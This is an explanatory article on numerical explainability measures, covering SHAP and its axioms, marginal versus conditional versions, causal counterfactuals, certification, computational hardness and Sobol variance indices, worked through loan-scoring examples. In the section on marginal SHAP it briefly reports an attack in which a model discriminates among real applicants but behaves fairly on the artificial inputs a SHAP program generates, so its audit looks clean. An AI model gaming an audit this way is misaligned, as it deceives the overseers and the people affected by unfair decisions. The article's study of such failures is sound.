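# Quantitative measures of explainability and what they can certify about model reasoning

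## What is being measured when explainability is given a number?

Explainable AI (XAI) is machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. Some explanations are pictures or sentences, but many are numbers, such as a score for how much each input contributed to a decision, or the percentage of a model's variation associated with one input. Other numbers are used to rate the explanations themselves. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) attribute much of the confusion in the field to researchers often leaving unclear what they are trying to explain. This problem also affects numerical measures of explainability.

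### Models and black boxes

A trained model is a function that takes a list of features (input variables such as income, a pixel or a word) and returns an output such as a probability of default. Training determines the function by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of past examples. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the model as f and put no condition on its internal structure, so it may be a deep neural network or a single line of arithmetic.

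The line of arithmetic is easier to think about. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that looks at two features, annual salary and bank balance, both in dollars, and computes

score = salary + 5 × balance − 225,000.

The lender grants the loan if the score is zero or higher. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 scores −25,000, so the lender refuses the loan, and anyone who has the formula can see why.

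A black box is a model for which people cannot do this, even when they can see its inputs and outputs. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) treats opacity as relative to an audience, so a model may be opaque to a loan officer but clear to its developers. Researchers mostly explain black boxes with post-hoc methods, which produce an explanation of a finished model.

Such an explanation may be local or global. A local explanation concerns one prediction (why was this applicant refused?), while a global explanation concerns the model as a whole (how does it treat salary in general?). The difference hardly matters for the lender's formula, because an extra dollar of salary adds one point to everybody's score, but it matters a great deal in more complicated models. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), an audit of explanations that language models wrote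 for credit-risk predictions, examined feature attributions, which list how much each feature contributed to an output. Predicted risk responded more strongly to income than to any other feature, but the more common direction of income's contribution held for only 53% of the applicants. Income raised the predicted risk when it came with a large loan and lowered it otherwise, which is a sensible pattern for a model to learn. It can therefore be true that income raised one applicant's predicted risk, even though it is false that income raises predicted risk in the model as a whole.

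### A property of the model, or the quality of an explanation

People use "explainability" to mean a property of a model or a property of an explanation. Writers also disagree about whether "interpretability" is a synonym. In the interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants used "explainability" for accounts of a model's outputs and "interpretability" for its inner workings. *GFGE* (2026) finds three rival positions on how the two words relate, and no consensus.

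In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) call a model explainable if there is an explanation that is accurate to the model, understandable to its audience, and fit for its purpose. The model is "explained" once someone has produced and verified such an explanation. Their test is to divide the model into parts, state and verify what each part does, and then do the same for how the parts combine. A regression with five variables passes easily. A regression with 10,000 variables has the same form, and each coefficient is still easy to describe, but most readers can't grasp the whole from being told that "10,000 features add up". It fails the second half of the test unless the features fall into meaningful groups.

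Even a small neural network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 connections. These connections have more than 10 to the power 100 subsets, too many to search exhaustively for parts with a distinct function, though a more selective search might find them. Merry and colleagues offer their test only as a sufficient condition, so a network that fails it may still be explainable. They also give a complete explanation of a simpler model, PREDICT, which about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use to estimate heart-disease risk and which has 12 predictors and three interaction terms.

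Merry and colleagues caution against turning this into a percentage, such as "90% of the model's structure explained", because it is hard to know in advance which part of a model is most important to explain, and that part could be in the unexplained 10%.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that explainability depends on the model and also on who needs the explanation and what for. Of 617 explainability papers they surveyed from three leading machine learning conferences, only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve, though 56% claimed to test faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the model does. These figures are rough, because a language model read the papers and its answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 25. Still, the wide gap suggests that many researchers are scoring explanations against a goal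 they never formally defined.

The quality of an explanation can differ from the quality of the model it explains. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2026), a review that sorts published quality metrics into 41 groups, illustrates this with heatmaps over a photograph that a model has labelled "bird". If a heatmap highlights the wrong part of the picture, the model may have relied on that part, in which case the heatmap is faithful and the model is flawed, or the model may have relied on the bird, in which case the heatmap is wrong. Someone looking at the picture cannot tell which. A heatmap that highlights the bird is also inconclusive, because a bad explanation of a bad model can happen to highlight the right area. Comparing the heatmap with a known correct explanation would settle the question, but for most models nobody has one, because that would require already knowing how the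 model reached its output.

### Three objects of an explanation

Freiesleben and König list three things an explanation can be about: the real-world quantity that the model predicts, the model's prediction, and some intermediate element of the model. For the lender, these are whether applicants repay their loans, the function from salary and balance to a decision, and the computation the software uses to reach that decision. The sentence "income matters" can be about any of the three.

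If "income matters" is a claim about the world, it means that people who earn more repay more reliably because they earn more. The lender's formula alone is no evidence for this, because the lender could have made it up. Afroogh and colleagues point out that a post-hoc method can mark age as important to a loan decision without showing whether age affects creditworthiness, stands in for another variable, or carries a historical bias in the training data.

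Attribution scores can overstate or understate a feature's causal effect, as Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) show in *FADO* using small simulated worlds where the causes are known. They scored features with SHAP, a family of methods that uses the Shapley value from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. A feature that was merely an effect of the outcome got a high score, although changing it would not change the outcome. A feature that did affect the outcome, but only through another of the model's inputs, got a low score. Neither score is wrong about the model, but both can mislead a reader who uses them to decide what to change in the world.

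As a claim about the input-output function, "income matters" means that different salaries give different scores. This is true of the lender's formula, and it can be shown without any data on loan repayment. If the refused applicant's salary rises from 75,000 to 100,000 while the balance stays at 25,000, the refusal becomes an approval.

As a claim about internal reasoning, it concerns the intermediate steps, and here the function is not enough. Imagine two programs. Program A multiplies the balance by five and adds the salary. Program B first works out how far the balance exceeds 30% of the salary, multiplies that excess by five, and then adds 2.5 times the salary. Both subtract 225,000 at the end. The results are identical, because

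5 × (balance − 0.3 × salary) + 2.5 × salary = salary + 5 × balance.

Program B judges savings relative to income, and program A does not. Yet the two programs give the same output for every possible applicant, so comparing inputs with outputs cannot distinguish them. Any measure computed only from the input-output function must therefore give A and B the same score. Without some further assumption, that score cannot guarantee a statement that is true of one program and false of the other.

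To tell them apart, one has to look inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability aims to do this by studying the network's representations and computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and contrasts it with behavioural evaluation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) requires a satisfactory mechanistic explanation to identify what algorithm the network follows and where in the network each step takes place.

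### Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

Claims about what would happen if something changed need some vocabulary from the study of causation. A causal graph is a diagram without cycles whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. In the loan example there are three variables, and Karimi and colleagues draw an arrow from salary to balance, because people save part of what they earn, and arrows from both salary and balance to the decision. They also put an equation behind the first arrow:

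balance = 0.3 × salary + U.

U stands for everything else that affects savings, such as rent, thrift or an inheritance. A structural causal model consists of a graph, a set of such equations and a probability distribution for the background factors.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged, which differs from observing the variable. People with 30,000 in the bank will tend to have higher salaries than people with 25,000, because people save from their salaries. But if a relative gives the refused applicant 5,000, the balance goes up and the salary stays at 75,000. In the graph, intervening on the balance removes the arrow from salary to balance. Intervening on the salary keeps that arrow, so the balance changes too.

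A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened to a particular individual had some variable been different. For example, would this applicant have got the loan on a salary of 85,000? The calculation first recovers the applicant's own U from the facts: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500. It then sets the salary to 85,000 and keeps U fixed. The balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000, and the score is 85,000 + 140,000 − 225,000 = 0, which is just enough for the loan. So the applicant would have needed a raise of 10,000, compared with 25,000 if the balance is held fixed.

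Confusingly, the XAI literature also uses the term "counterfactual explanation", usually for the smallest change to the inputs that flips the output, ignoring any causal graph. One example is "You would have got the loan on a salary of 100,000", which is correct about the formula but overstates the raise the applicant needs.

Ignoring the graph can also make advice too optimistic. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) consider a lender that requires income to exceed spending by at least one unit, and an applicant with income 1 and spending 0.5. If spending stayed fixed, half a unit more income would be enough. But if each extra unit of income adds half a unit of spending, that raise brings income to 1.5 and spending to 0.75, and the lender refuses again because the gap is only 0.75. The applicant needs a whole extra unit of income. If spending rose as fast as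 income, no raise would be enough.

Plečko and colleagues add that a counterfactual keeps the individual's background factors fixed, while in practice these can change over time. Someone who applies again next year may face different rent or different luck, so a change that would have worked the first time may not work when they reapply.

### What it takes to certify a statement

A measure certifies a statement if, under stated assumptions, a given value of the measure guarantees that the statement is true. A certificate therefore has to specify the claim, the inputs it covers, the assumptions, and the probability that it is wrong.

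The lender's formula lets us certify that a higher salary, with the balance held fixed, never turns an approval into a refusal. This claim covers every possible salary and balance, and it assumes that the software computes the formula correctly. Under that assumption, the probability of error is zero, because salary has a positive coefficient in the score.

Now suppose that the model is a black box, and an auditor can only try it out. The auditor draws 1,000 applicants at random, raises each salary by 1,000 dollars, and finds no approval that turns into a refusal. Merry and colleagues distinguish a mathematical derivation, which shows why a claim must be true, from an experiment, which shows that the claim is consistent with what people have observed. The auditor's result is evidence for the original claim but doesn't certify it, since an applicant the auditor never drew could be an exception.

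The auditor can still certify a weaker claim from the same run. If more than 0.3% of applicants were exceptions, a run of 1,000 without one would occur less than 5% of the time (0.997 to the power 1,000 is just under 0.05). The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of applicants are exceptions. This applies only to raises of 1,000 dollars and to the population the auditor sampled, so it is not guaranteed to hold if next year's applicants are different.

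A guarantee about an explanation can depend heavily on its assumptions. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed, in general, to produce the intended input, and hence the intended decision, exactly when those features have no effects on other features. That condition fails for the applicant with rising expenses, so the guarantee does not apply. A certificate also establishes only the property that was proved. The proof that a higher salary never hurts would still hold if salary had nothing to do with repayment.

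### The families of measure

The table groups the main families of measures by the question each is used to answer. Two of them depend on causal assumptions about the features. Flaxman and colleagues estimate how much intervening on each feature would change the outcome on average. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) extends Sobol indices, an older measure of variance shares, to features that influence one another.

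| Family | Question it answers | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, including SHAP | How much did each feature contribute to this prediction, compared with a chosen reference? | The input-output function |
| Sobol indices | What share of the output's variance is due to this feature, alone or with its interactions? | The input-output function, over a distribution of independent inputs |
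| Counterfactual explainability (Gao and Zhao) | What share of the outcome's variance changes if one redraws the intrinsic noise of this variable? | The world or the model, under an assumed causal graph |
| Feature intervention effects (Flaxman and colleagues) | Would setting this feature to another value change the outcome, and by how much? | The world, under causal assumptions |
| Faithfulness tests | Does the explanation match what the model does? | The quality of an explanation |
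| Stability tests | Does the explanation stay the same after a slight change to the input, the random seed or the trained model? | The quality of an explanation |
| Formal certificates | Does a precise statement hold over a stated set of inputs, for certain or with a stated probability? | Usually the input-output function |
| Mechanistic analysis | Which algorithm does the network follow, and where? | Internal reasoning |

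## How does SHAP divide a prediction among its inputs?

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the model's input features, and the amount to divide is the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction.

### From coalitions to scores

Suppose a lender scores applicants on two yes/no features. Feature a is 1 if the applicant has a steady job, b is 1 if the applicant owns a home, and the score is

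f = 10 + 20a + 10b + 20ab.

An applicant with neither a steady job nor a home of their own scores 10. A job alone raises the score to 30, a home alone raises it to 20, and both together raise it to 60. Both together add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra amount is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both features are present. Suppose half of all applicants have a steady job, half own a home, and neither fact predicts the other. The average score is then 30, so an applicant with both scores 30 points above average. SHAP divides those 30 points between the job and the home.

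Imagine learning the applicant's features one at a time. A coalition is a set of features that we already know, and the value function v gives the score we would expect on that knowledge:

- knowing nothing, v = 30;
- knowing only the job, v = 45, the average of 30 and 60;
- knowing only the home, v = 40, the average of 20 and 60;
- knowing both, v = 60.

The marginal contribution of a feature is the change in v when that feature joins a coalition. If we learn about the job first, v rises from 30 to 45, a contribution of 15. If we already know about the home, learning about the job raises v from 40 to 60, a contribution of 20. The order matters because the features interact, and nothing about the applicant determines which order is right. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders. The job gets (15 + 20) / 2 = 17.5 points and the home gets (10 + 15) / 2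 = 12.5, which add up to the full 30-point rise.

With n features there are n! possible orders. The features that come before feature i are exactly the coalition S in |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! of them, where |S| is the number of features in S, because the members of S can arrive in any order and so can the features that come after i. This gives the general formula:

score of i = sum, over every coalition S without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

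Without the job, this applicant's score would fall by 40 points, from 60 to 20, although the job's SHAP value is only 17.5. SHAP values also differ from one applicant to the next. Someone with a job but no home scores 30, which is the average, and the formula gives +12.5 for the job and −12.5 for the lack of a home.

### Why average over orders?

Averaging over orders may look arbitrary, but it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

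- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole gap between the prediction and the average.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores.
- Null player: a feature that never contributes anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

The loan example shows why these axioms allow only one division. Knowing the job raises the prediction 15 above the average of 30, knowing the home raises it 10, and knowing both raises it 30, which is 5 more than the separate amounts combined. So v is the sum of three simpler games. The first has the value 15 whenever we know the job, the second has 10 whenever we know the home, and the third has 5 only when we know both. By efficiency and the null player axiom, the 15 goes entirely to the job and the 10 entirely to the home. By symmetry and efficiency,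 the features split the 5 equally. Additivity lets us add these results, which again gives 17.5 for the job and 12.5 for the home. The same argument works for any number of features, because every value function is a sum of games that are each nonzero only when we know all the features in some group.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that dropping symmetry, the null player axiom or additivity allows other ways of dividing the total. The case for the Shapley value therefore depends on the case for each axiom.

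SHAP divides each joint effect equally among the scores of the features involved, so with 20 features one score can combine 524,288 such shares without showing them separately. Ulrike von Luxburg, a machine learning theorist, raised this problem in a 2023 talk. According to an account of the talk by Jessica, a statistics blogger, SHAP provably does the right thing for models without interactions, but for complex models it averages over so many interactions that the result may mean little.

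### What Lundberg and Lee added

Researchers used Shapley values to explain models before SHAP existed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) lists three such methods, and its contribution was to unify them with three methods that did not use Shapley values. All six explain a prediction as a base value plus one number for each feature present. One of them, LIME, gets its numbers by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of the input.

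They then showed that the Shapley value is the only method of this form that has three properties. Local accuracy means that the sum equals the prediction, and missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's score does not go down. LIME with its usual settings can violate local accuracy or consistency.

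Lundberg and Lee also checked whether people find the division natural. In one test, 52 participants heard about three men who won a dollar for each question that the best of them answered correctly. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they won 5 dollars. The Shapley division is 3, 2 and 0, because the two better players share the 4 dollars that either could have won alone, and the best player keeps the extra dollar. The participants' divisions agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. This is some evidence that the division seems fair to people who fully understand the game, but it doesn't tell us much about black boxes, which people don't fully understand.

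### What does it mean for a feature to be missing?

The axioms determine the scores only after someone has chosen v. Most models need a value for every feature, so "the output when we know only the job" is undefined until we decide how to handle the home. Sarpong and Commey say this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

The marginal version keeps the known features at the applicant's values and draws the missing ones from the whole population, ignoring any connection between known and missing features. The conditional version averages only over people who share the applicant's known values. When features are independent, as in the loan example, the two versions give the same result.

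They differ when features depend on each other. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an extreme case in which feature b always copies feature a, both are 1 in half of cases and 0 in the rest, and the model is f = a. For a person with a = b = 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide between the two features.

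| | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| v, knowing nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v, knowing only a | 1 | 1 |
| v, knowing only b | 0.5 | 1 |
| v, knowing both | 1 | 1 |
| Score of a | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Score of b | 0 | 0.25 |

The two versions differ only when we know b but not a. The marginal version holds b at 1 and draws a from the whole population, so half the time it gives the model a = 0 and b = 1, a combination that never occurs. The conditional version draws a only from people with b = 1. They all have a = 1, so learning b raises the expected output to 1, and b gets credit even though the model doesn't use it.

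Evaluating a model on impossible inputs does no harm when f = a, but it can mislead when f = 101a − 100b. The two models give the same output for every person who could exist, because a and b are always equal. The second model's marginal scores are 50.5 for a and −50 for b, while its conditional scores are still 0.25 each. Marginal scores therefore depend on how the model behaves on inputs that the training data doesn't cover. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack based on this, in which a model discriminates among real people but behaves fairly on the artificial inputs that a SHAP program generates, so its scores look fair.

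A third version, the baseline version, fills in missing features from one fixed reference input. If the reference is an applicant with neither a job nor a home, the scores in the loan example become 30 and 20, because there are now 50 points to divide instead of 30. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that with so many versions, the uniqueness theorem no longer justifies any particular set of scores. The axioms apply to v, which can lack properties that the model has. In the copying example, b does not affect the model's output, but it is not a null player in the conditional v.

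The name "SHAP" covers more than one version of the method. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but, to make the calculation practical, suggested treating the features as independent, which gives the marginal version. A published SHAP score is hard to interpret without knowing which version the software computed.

### Which version to use

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version by distinguishing a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. The entered numbers cause the output, regardless of how the real characteristics affect one another. To find the effect of one number, we should set it and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as the marginal version does. Many papers therefore call this version "interventional", but it intervenes only on the program's inputs. It doesn't account for how changing a real characteristic,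 such as salary, would affect the others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a separate version that uses a causal graph to include those effects.

The marginal version also never gives credit to a feature that the model does not use. This is useful in a fairness audit, where the auditor may want to confirm that a model does not use a sensitive feature. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten available features. The conditional version also gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

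Advocates of the conditional version object to the use of impossible inputs. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) shows that splicing some pixels of one handwritten digit into other images produces pictures unlike anything in the data. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. But they measure error as distance from the conditional scores, which Janzing and colleagues think are the wrong target, so the accuracy comparison can't settle the dispute.

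Giving credit to unused features can also be useful. If a lender removes a sensitive feature but keeps a close proxy for it, the conditional version can show that predictions still follow the sensitive feature. But the size of that credit is hard to interpret because it depends on which features the analyst includes. In the copying example, adding a third copy lowers every score from 0.25 to about 0.17 without changing the model. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore get different results.

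Conditional expectations are also difficult to estimate. With continuous features such as exact income, nobody else in the data may have the same value. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if all of a person's values are unique and the analyst uses the raw data, every feature gets the same score. The first feature in any order identifies the person completely, so it gets all the credit, and every feature comes first equally often. Averaging over people with similar values avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the analyst requires those people to be.

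Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by their scores, and reset the top features one by one to the population average. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost inevitable because they used a logistic regression, which is linear before its final step. For a linear model, a feature's marginal score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much resetting the feature changes the output.

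A second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The model tended to rely on one gene from each correlated group, sometimes the wrong one. Conditional scores spread credit across the group and identified more of the 40 true genes. With a type of model that itself spreads weight across correlated genes, the marginal scores also reflected the correlations better, so part of the problem was the choice of model.

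I would therefore not call either version the correct one.

Marginal scores describe the program's behaviour, including on inputs that never occur, while conditional scores describe how much knowing each feature helps predict the program's output in a particular population.

### Computing the scores

The formula uses the value of v for every coalition, and n features have 2^n coalitions. Ten features have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion. Each value of v is an average over many model runs, so programs usually estimate the scores rather than compute them exactly.

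The simplest method is to draw random orders, add the features one at a time in each order, and average each feature's contributions. In the loan example, the job contributes 15 points in one order and 20 in the other, so an average over 100 random orders would typically differ from the exact value of 17.5 by about a quarter of a point.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for one number per feature such that, for each coalition, the numbers of its members add up as closely as possible to v minus the average prediction. A coalition of k features gets the weight

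(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. The empty and full coalitions must fit exactly. In the loan example, this means choosing scores for the job and the home that add up to 30 and are as close as possible to 15 and 10. Since 15 and 10 add up to only 25, they fall 5 short of the required total. The weights are equal, so the regression adds 2.5 to each, giving 17.5 and 12.5.

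With all coalitions included, the regression gives the exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP usually uses a sample of coalitions, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes that this sample is often orders of magnitude smaller than the full set. The estimates converge to the exact values as the sample grows. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) shows that, for bounded value functions, a sample size proportional to n × (log n)⁴ is enough for the estimate to behave like an ordinary sample average, with other errors negligible. That is far fewer than the full 2ⁿ coalitions. A larger sample brings the estimates closer to the Shapley values of the chosen v, but it does not correct for an unsuitable v.

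SHAP scores can be computed faster for decision trees. A tree applies a series of tests to the input and ends at a leaf that holds the prediction, so a coalition affects the result only by changing which leaves the input can reach. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which tracks the share of all coalitions reaching each leaf instead of trying the coalitions separately. By additivity, a feature's score for a sum of trees is the sum of its scores for each tree. The running time grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, that product is 80,000, regardless of the number of features.

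### When exact scores are feasible

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that with independent features, computing SHAP scores is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. The average can be computed from the scores because, by efficiency, they add up to the prediction minus the average. To compute the scores from averages, they calculate the model's average output under several altered distributions, each shifted by a different amount towards the values of the input being explained. These averages form a system of linear equations, whose solution gives the coalition totals used in the Shapley formula.

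The average is easy to compute for linear models and decision trees. For logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, computing it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. No one knows an efficient algorithm for such problems. Many people nonetheless regard logistic regression as easy to interpret. An analyst can avoid the difficulty by explaining the weighted sum instead of the probability, but the scores then divide a different quantity.

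Van den Broeck and colleagues also proved that computing exact conditional scores is #P-hard when the distribution is the rows of a dataset. TreeSHAP therefore cannot always compute these scores exactly for decision trees, unless efficient algorithms exist for all #P problems. By contrast, *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) showed that marginal scores can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees, even with many kinds of dependence between features. Scores are hard to compute for neural networks and for ensembles in which trees vote for a class, even with the baseline version.

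Computing exact SHAP scores is feasible for some restricted networks. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied networks whose weights and internal signals are all either −1 or +1. For these networks, computing SHAP takes polynomial time if the width of the layers is fixed, but it remains hard if only the number of layers is fixed.

These hardness results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the marginal scores of neural networks. Its algorithm divides the coalitions into groups, bounds a feature's contribution within each group, and splits the groups further until the bounds are tight enough. In the loan example, the job's contribution is always between 15 and 20, so its score must be too. Splitting the coalitions by whether they include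 the home gives exactly 17.5. The method handled far larger problems than earlier exact methods, though its running time can still grow exponentially with the number of features.

### Language models

With a language model, the features can be words, sentences or other parts of a prompt. A feature is usually made missing by deleting it, which resembles the baseline version with an empty text as the reference. The model's answer is text, so it has to be converted into a number before SHAP can divide it.

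Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, gave a language model lists of symptoms and asked for the likely disease, treating each symptom as a feature. They defined v as the similarity in meaning between the model's answers to a shortened list and to the full list, as measured by a second model. A symptom's score therefore measures how much that symptom helps reproduce the original answer, whether or not that answer is medically correct.

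Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers, which breaks efficiency. In the loan example, v for the job alone appears in the job's score and, with the opposite sign, in the home's. Suppose its true value is 45, but the program gets 47 the first time and 43 the second. The job's score becomes 18.5 and the home's becomes 13.5, which add up to 32 instead of 30.

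Naudot and colleagues solve this by caching, or storing and reusing, the first result for each coalition. If the program uses 47 both times, the scores are 18.5 and 11.5, and the total is 30 again. But the correct scores are 17.5 and 12.5, so scores can add up to the correct total and still contain random error. Caching can also make the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging several answers for each coalition reduces the random error, and caching those averages keeps the total correct.

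Caching also saves money by reducing the number of calls to the language model. For ten features, the direct calculation needs about 10,000 calls, while caching needs 1,024. A cheaper approximation considers only a few neighbouring features at a time and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. With groups of three, it needs on the order of 64 calls, but it violates efficiency and symmetry. Naudot and colleagues compared these methods on prompts with four to ten symptoms, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Cached scores agreed most consistently with the direct calculation, and removing one symptom at a time gave the least stable agreement. The direct calculation was itself random, so this comparison measures agreement with a noisy standard.

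Longer inputs make sampling unavoidable. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) treats pieces of a question and of an image as features, which can number in the thousands. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SHAP makes 500 extra model calls for each explanation by default, which is expensive when every call goes to a commercial service.

Researchers can sometimes avoid both sampling and randomness by using few prompt parts and reading the model's probabilities directly. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, did this with the question "3+2=". Before the question, they put at most one of seven instructions and any selection from ten worked examples, five of them wrong. They ran all 8,192 resulting prompts on two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, and scored each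 prompt by the probability the model gave the answer "5".

No prompt could contain two of the instructions, so many of the coalitions in the standard formula did not exist, and Lauziere and colleagues had to change the formula's weights. Wrong examples made both Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B perform worse, but correct examples did not always help. A regression that gave each prompt part a fixed effect explained 72% of the variation in Mistral-7B's results and 77% in GPT-OSS-20B's. The rest depended on how the parts combined, which a single number per part cannot show.

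## How much of the output's variance does each input account for?

SHAP scores explain one prediction at a time. To find out which inputs matter across a whole population, researchers often measure how much of the output's variance comes from each input. The variance is the average squared distance between a prediction and the mean prediction. This method belongs to global sensitivity analysis, a field that developed around computer simulations in physics and engineering. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) notes that a simulation may be very slow to run but has few inputs, while a machine learning model runs quickly but may have thousands. The standard theory assumes that the inputs are independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the others.

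### Splitting the variance

The lender's score from earlier is f = 10 + 20a + 10b + 20ab, where a stands for having a steady job and b for owning a home. The four kinds of applicant are equally common and score 10, 20, 30 and 60, with a mean of 30. The squared distances from the mean are 400, 100, 0 and 900, and their average, the variance, is 350.

Each score is the sum of four parts:

- the mean, 30;
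- the main effect of the job, which is +15 or −15, because applicants with a job average 45 and those without average 15;
- the main effect of the home, which is +10 or −10, because the two averages are 40 and 20;
- the interaction, which is whatever remains: +5 for applicants with both or neither, and −5 for those with exactly one.

For an applicant with both a job and a home, the output is 30 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 60, where 30 is the average output and the other terms are the effects of the job, the home and their interaction. These three effects average zero and are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances of 225, 100 and 25 add up to the output's total variance of 350.

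Statisticians call this the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), or the Hoeffding decomposition, after Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 work. Owen (2016), in *Sobol’ Indices*, traces the idea to a 1923 study of potatoes and illustrates it with invented yields for three fertilisers and four varieties. The average yield is 123 kg. The best fertiliser adds 19.4 kg on average and the best variety adds 13.3 kg, so without an interaction the two together would yield 155.7 kg. The yield in the table is 145 kg, so their interaction is −10.7 kg.

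The same split exists for any function of independent features that has a finite variance:

f(x) = sum of f_S(x_S) over every set S of features,

where f_S(x_S) is the expected output given the features in S, minus the terms for all smaller sets inside S. Independence makes any two different terms uncorrelated, so the variance of f is the sum of the variances of its terms. With 20 features there are more than a million terms, so analysts usually report just one or two numbers per feature.

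### Lower and upper indices

Ilya Sobol' proposed two such numbers in 1993. A feature's lower index is the share of variance that comes from its main effect. Its upper index, also called the total index, adds the share from every interaction that involves the feature. For the job, these are 225/350 = 0.643 and 250/350 = 0.714. For the home, they are 0.286 and 0.357.

Gao and Zhao draw these shares as a Venn diagram. In the loan example, the job's circle has an area of 250, the home's has an area of 125, and their overlap, the interaction, has an area of 25. An input's upper index is its whole circle, and its lower index is the part outside every other circle.

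In practical terms, the lower index measures how much the average prediction moves when the feature changes. The upper index measures how much variance is left, on average, once we know every other feature. For applicants who own a home, the job moves the score between 20 and 60, a variance of 400. For those who don't, it moves the score between 10 and 30, a variance of 100, so the average variance left is 250.

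The same input can have a lower index of 0 and an upper index of 1. Gao and Zhao take two independent variables that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the output be their product. This works like a staircase light with a switch at each end. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help us predict whether the light is on, so each lower index is 0. But flipping either switch always changes the light, so each upper index is 1. Someone who ranked the features by lower index would dismiss both as irrelevant.

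An upper index of zero guarantees that the feature makes no difference to the output, except perhaps on inputs with total probability zero, whereas a lower index of zero guarantees only that the average prediction stays the same as the feature varies. Sobol' therefore suggested fixing an input at a constant value when its upper index, rather than its lower one, is small.

### Redrawing one input

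Nobody has to compute all the terms to get these indices. The pick-freeze method redraws ("picks") some inputs, holds ("freezes") the others, and compares the outputs. To estimate the job's upper index, draw a random applicant and compute the score, then redraw only the job and compute the score again. The job's contribution to the variance, interactions included, is half the average squared difference:

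upper variance of a = ½ × E[(f(a, b) − f(a′, b))²],

where a′ is the redrawn value. Half the time the redraw gives the same job status, so the difference is 0. Otherwise it is 40 points for a homeowner and 20 for anyone else. The average squared difference is ½ × (1,600 + 400)/2 = 500, and half of that is 250, as before.

For the lower index, the method keeps the job fixed and redraws every other input. The job is then the only input the two scores share, so their covariance, a measure of how much they vary together, is 225.

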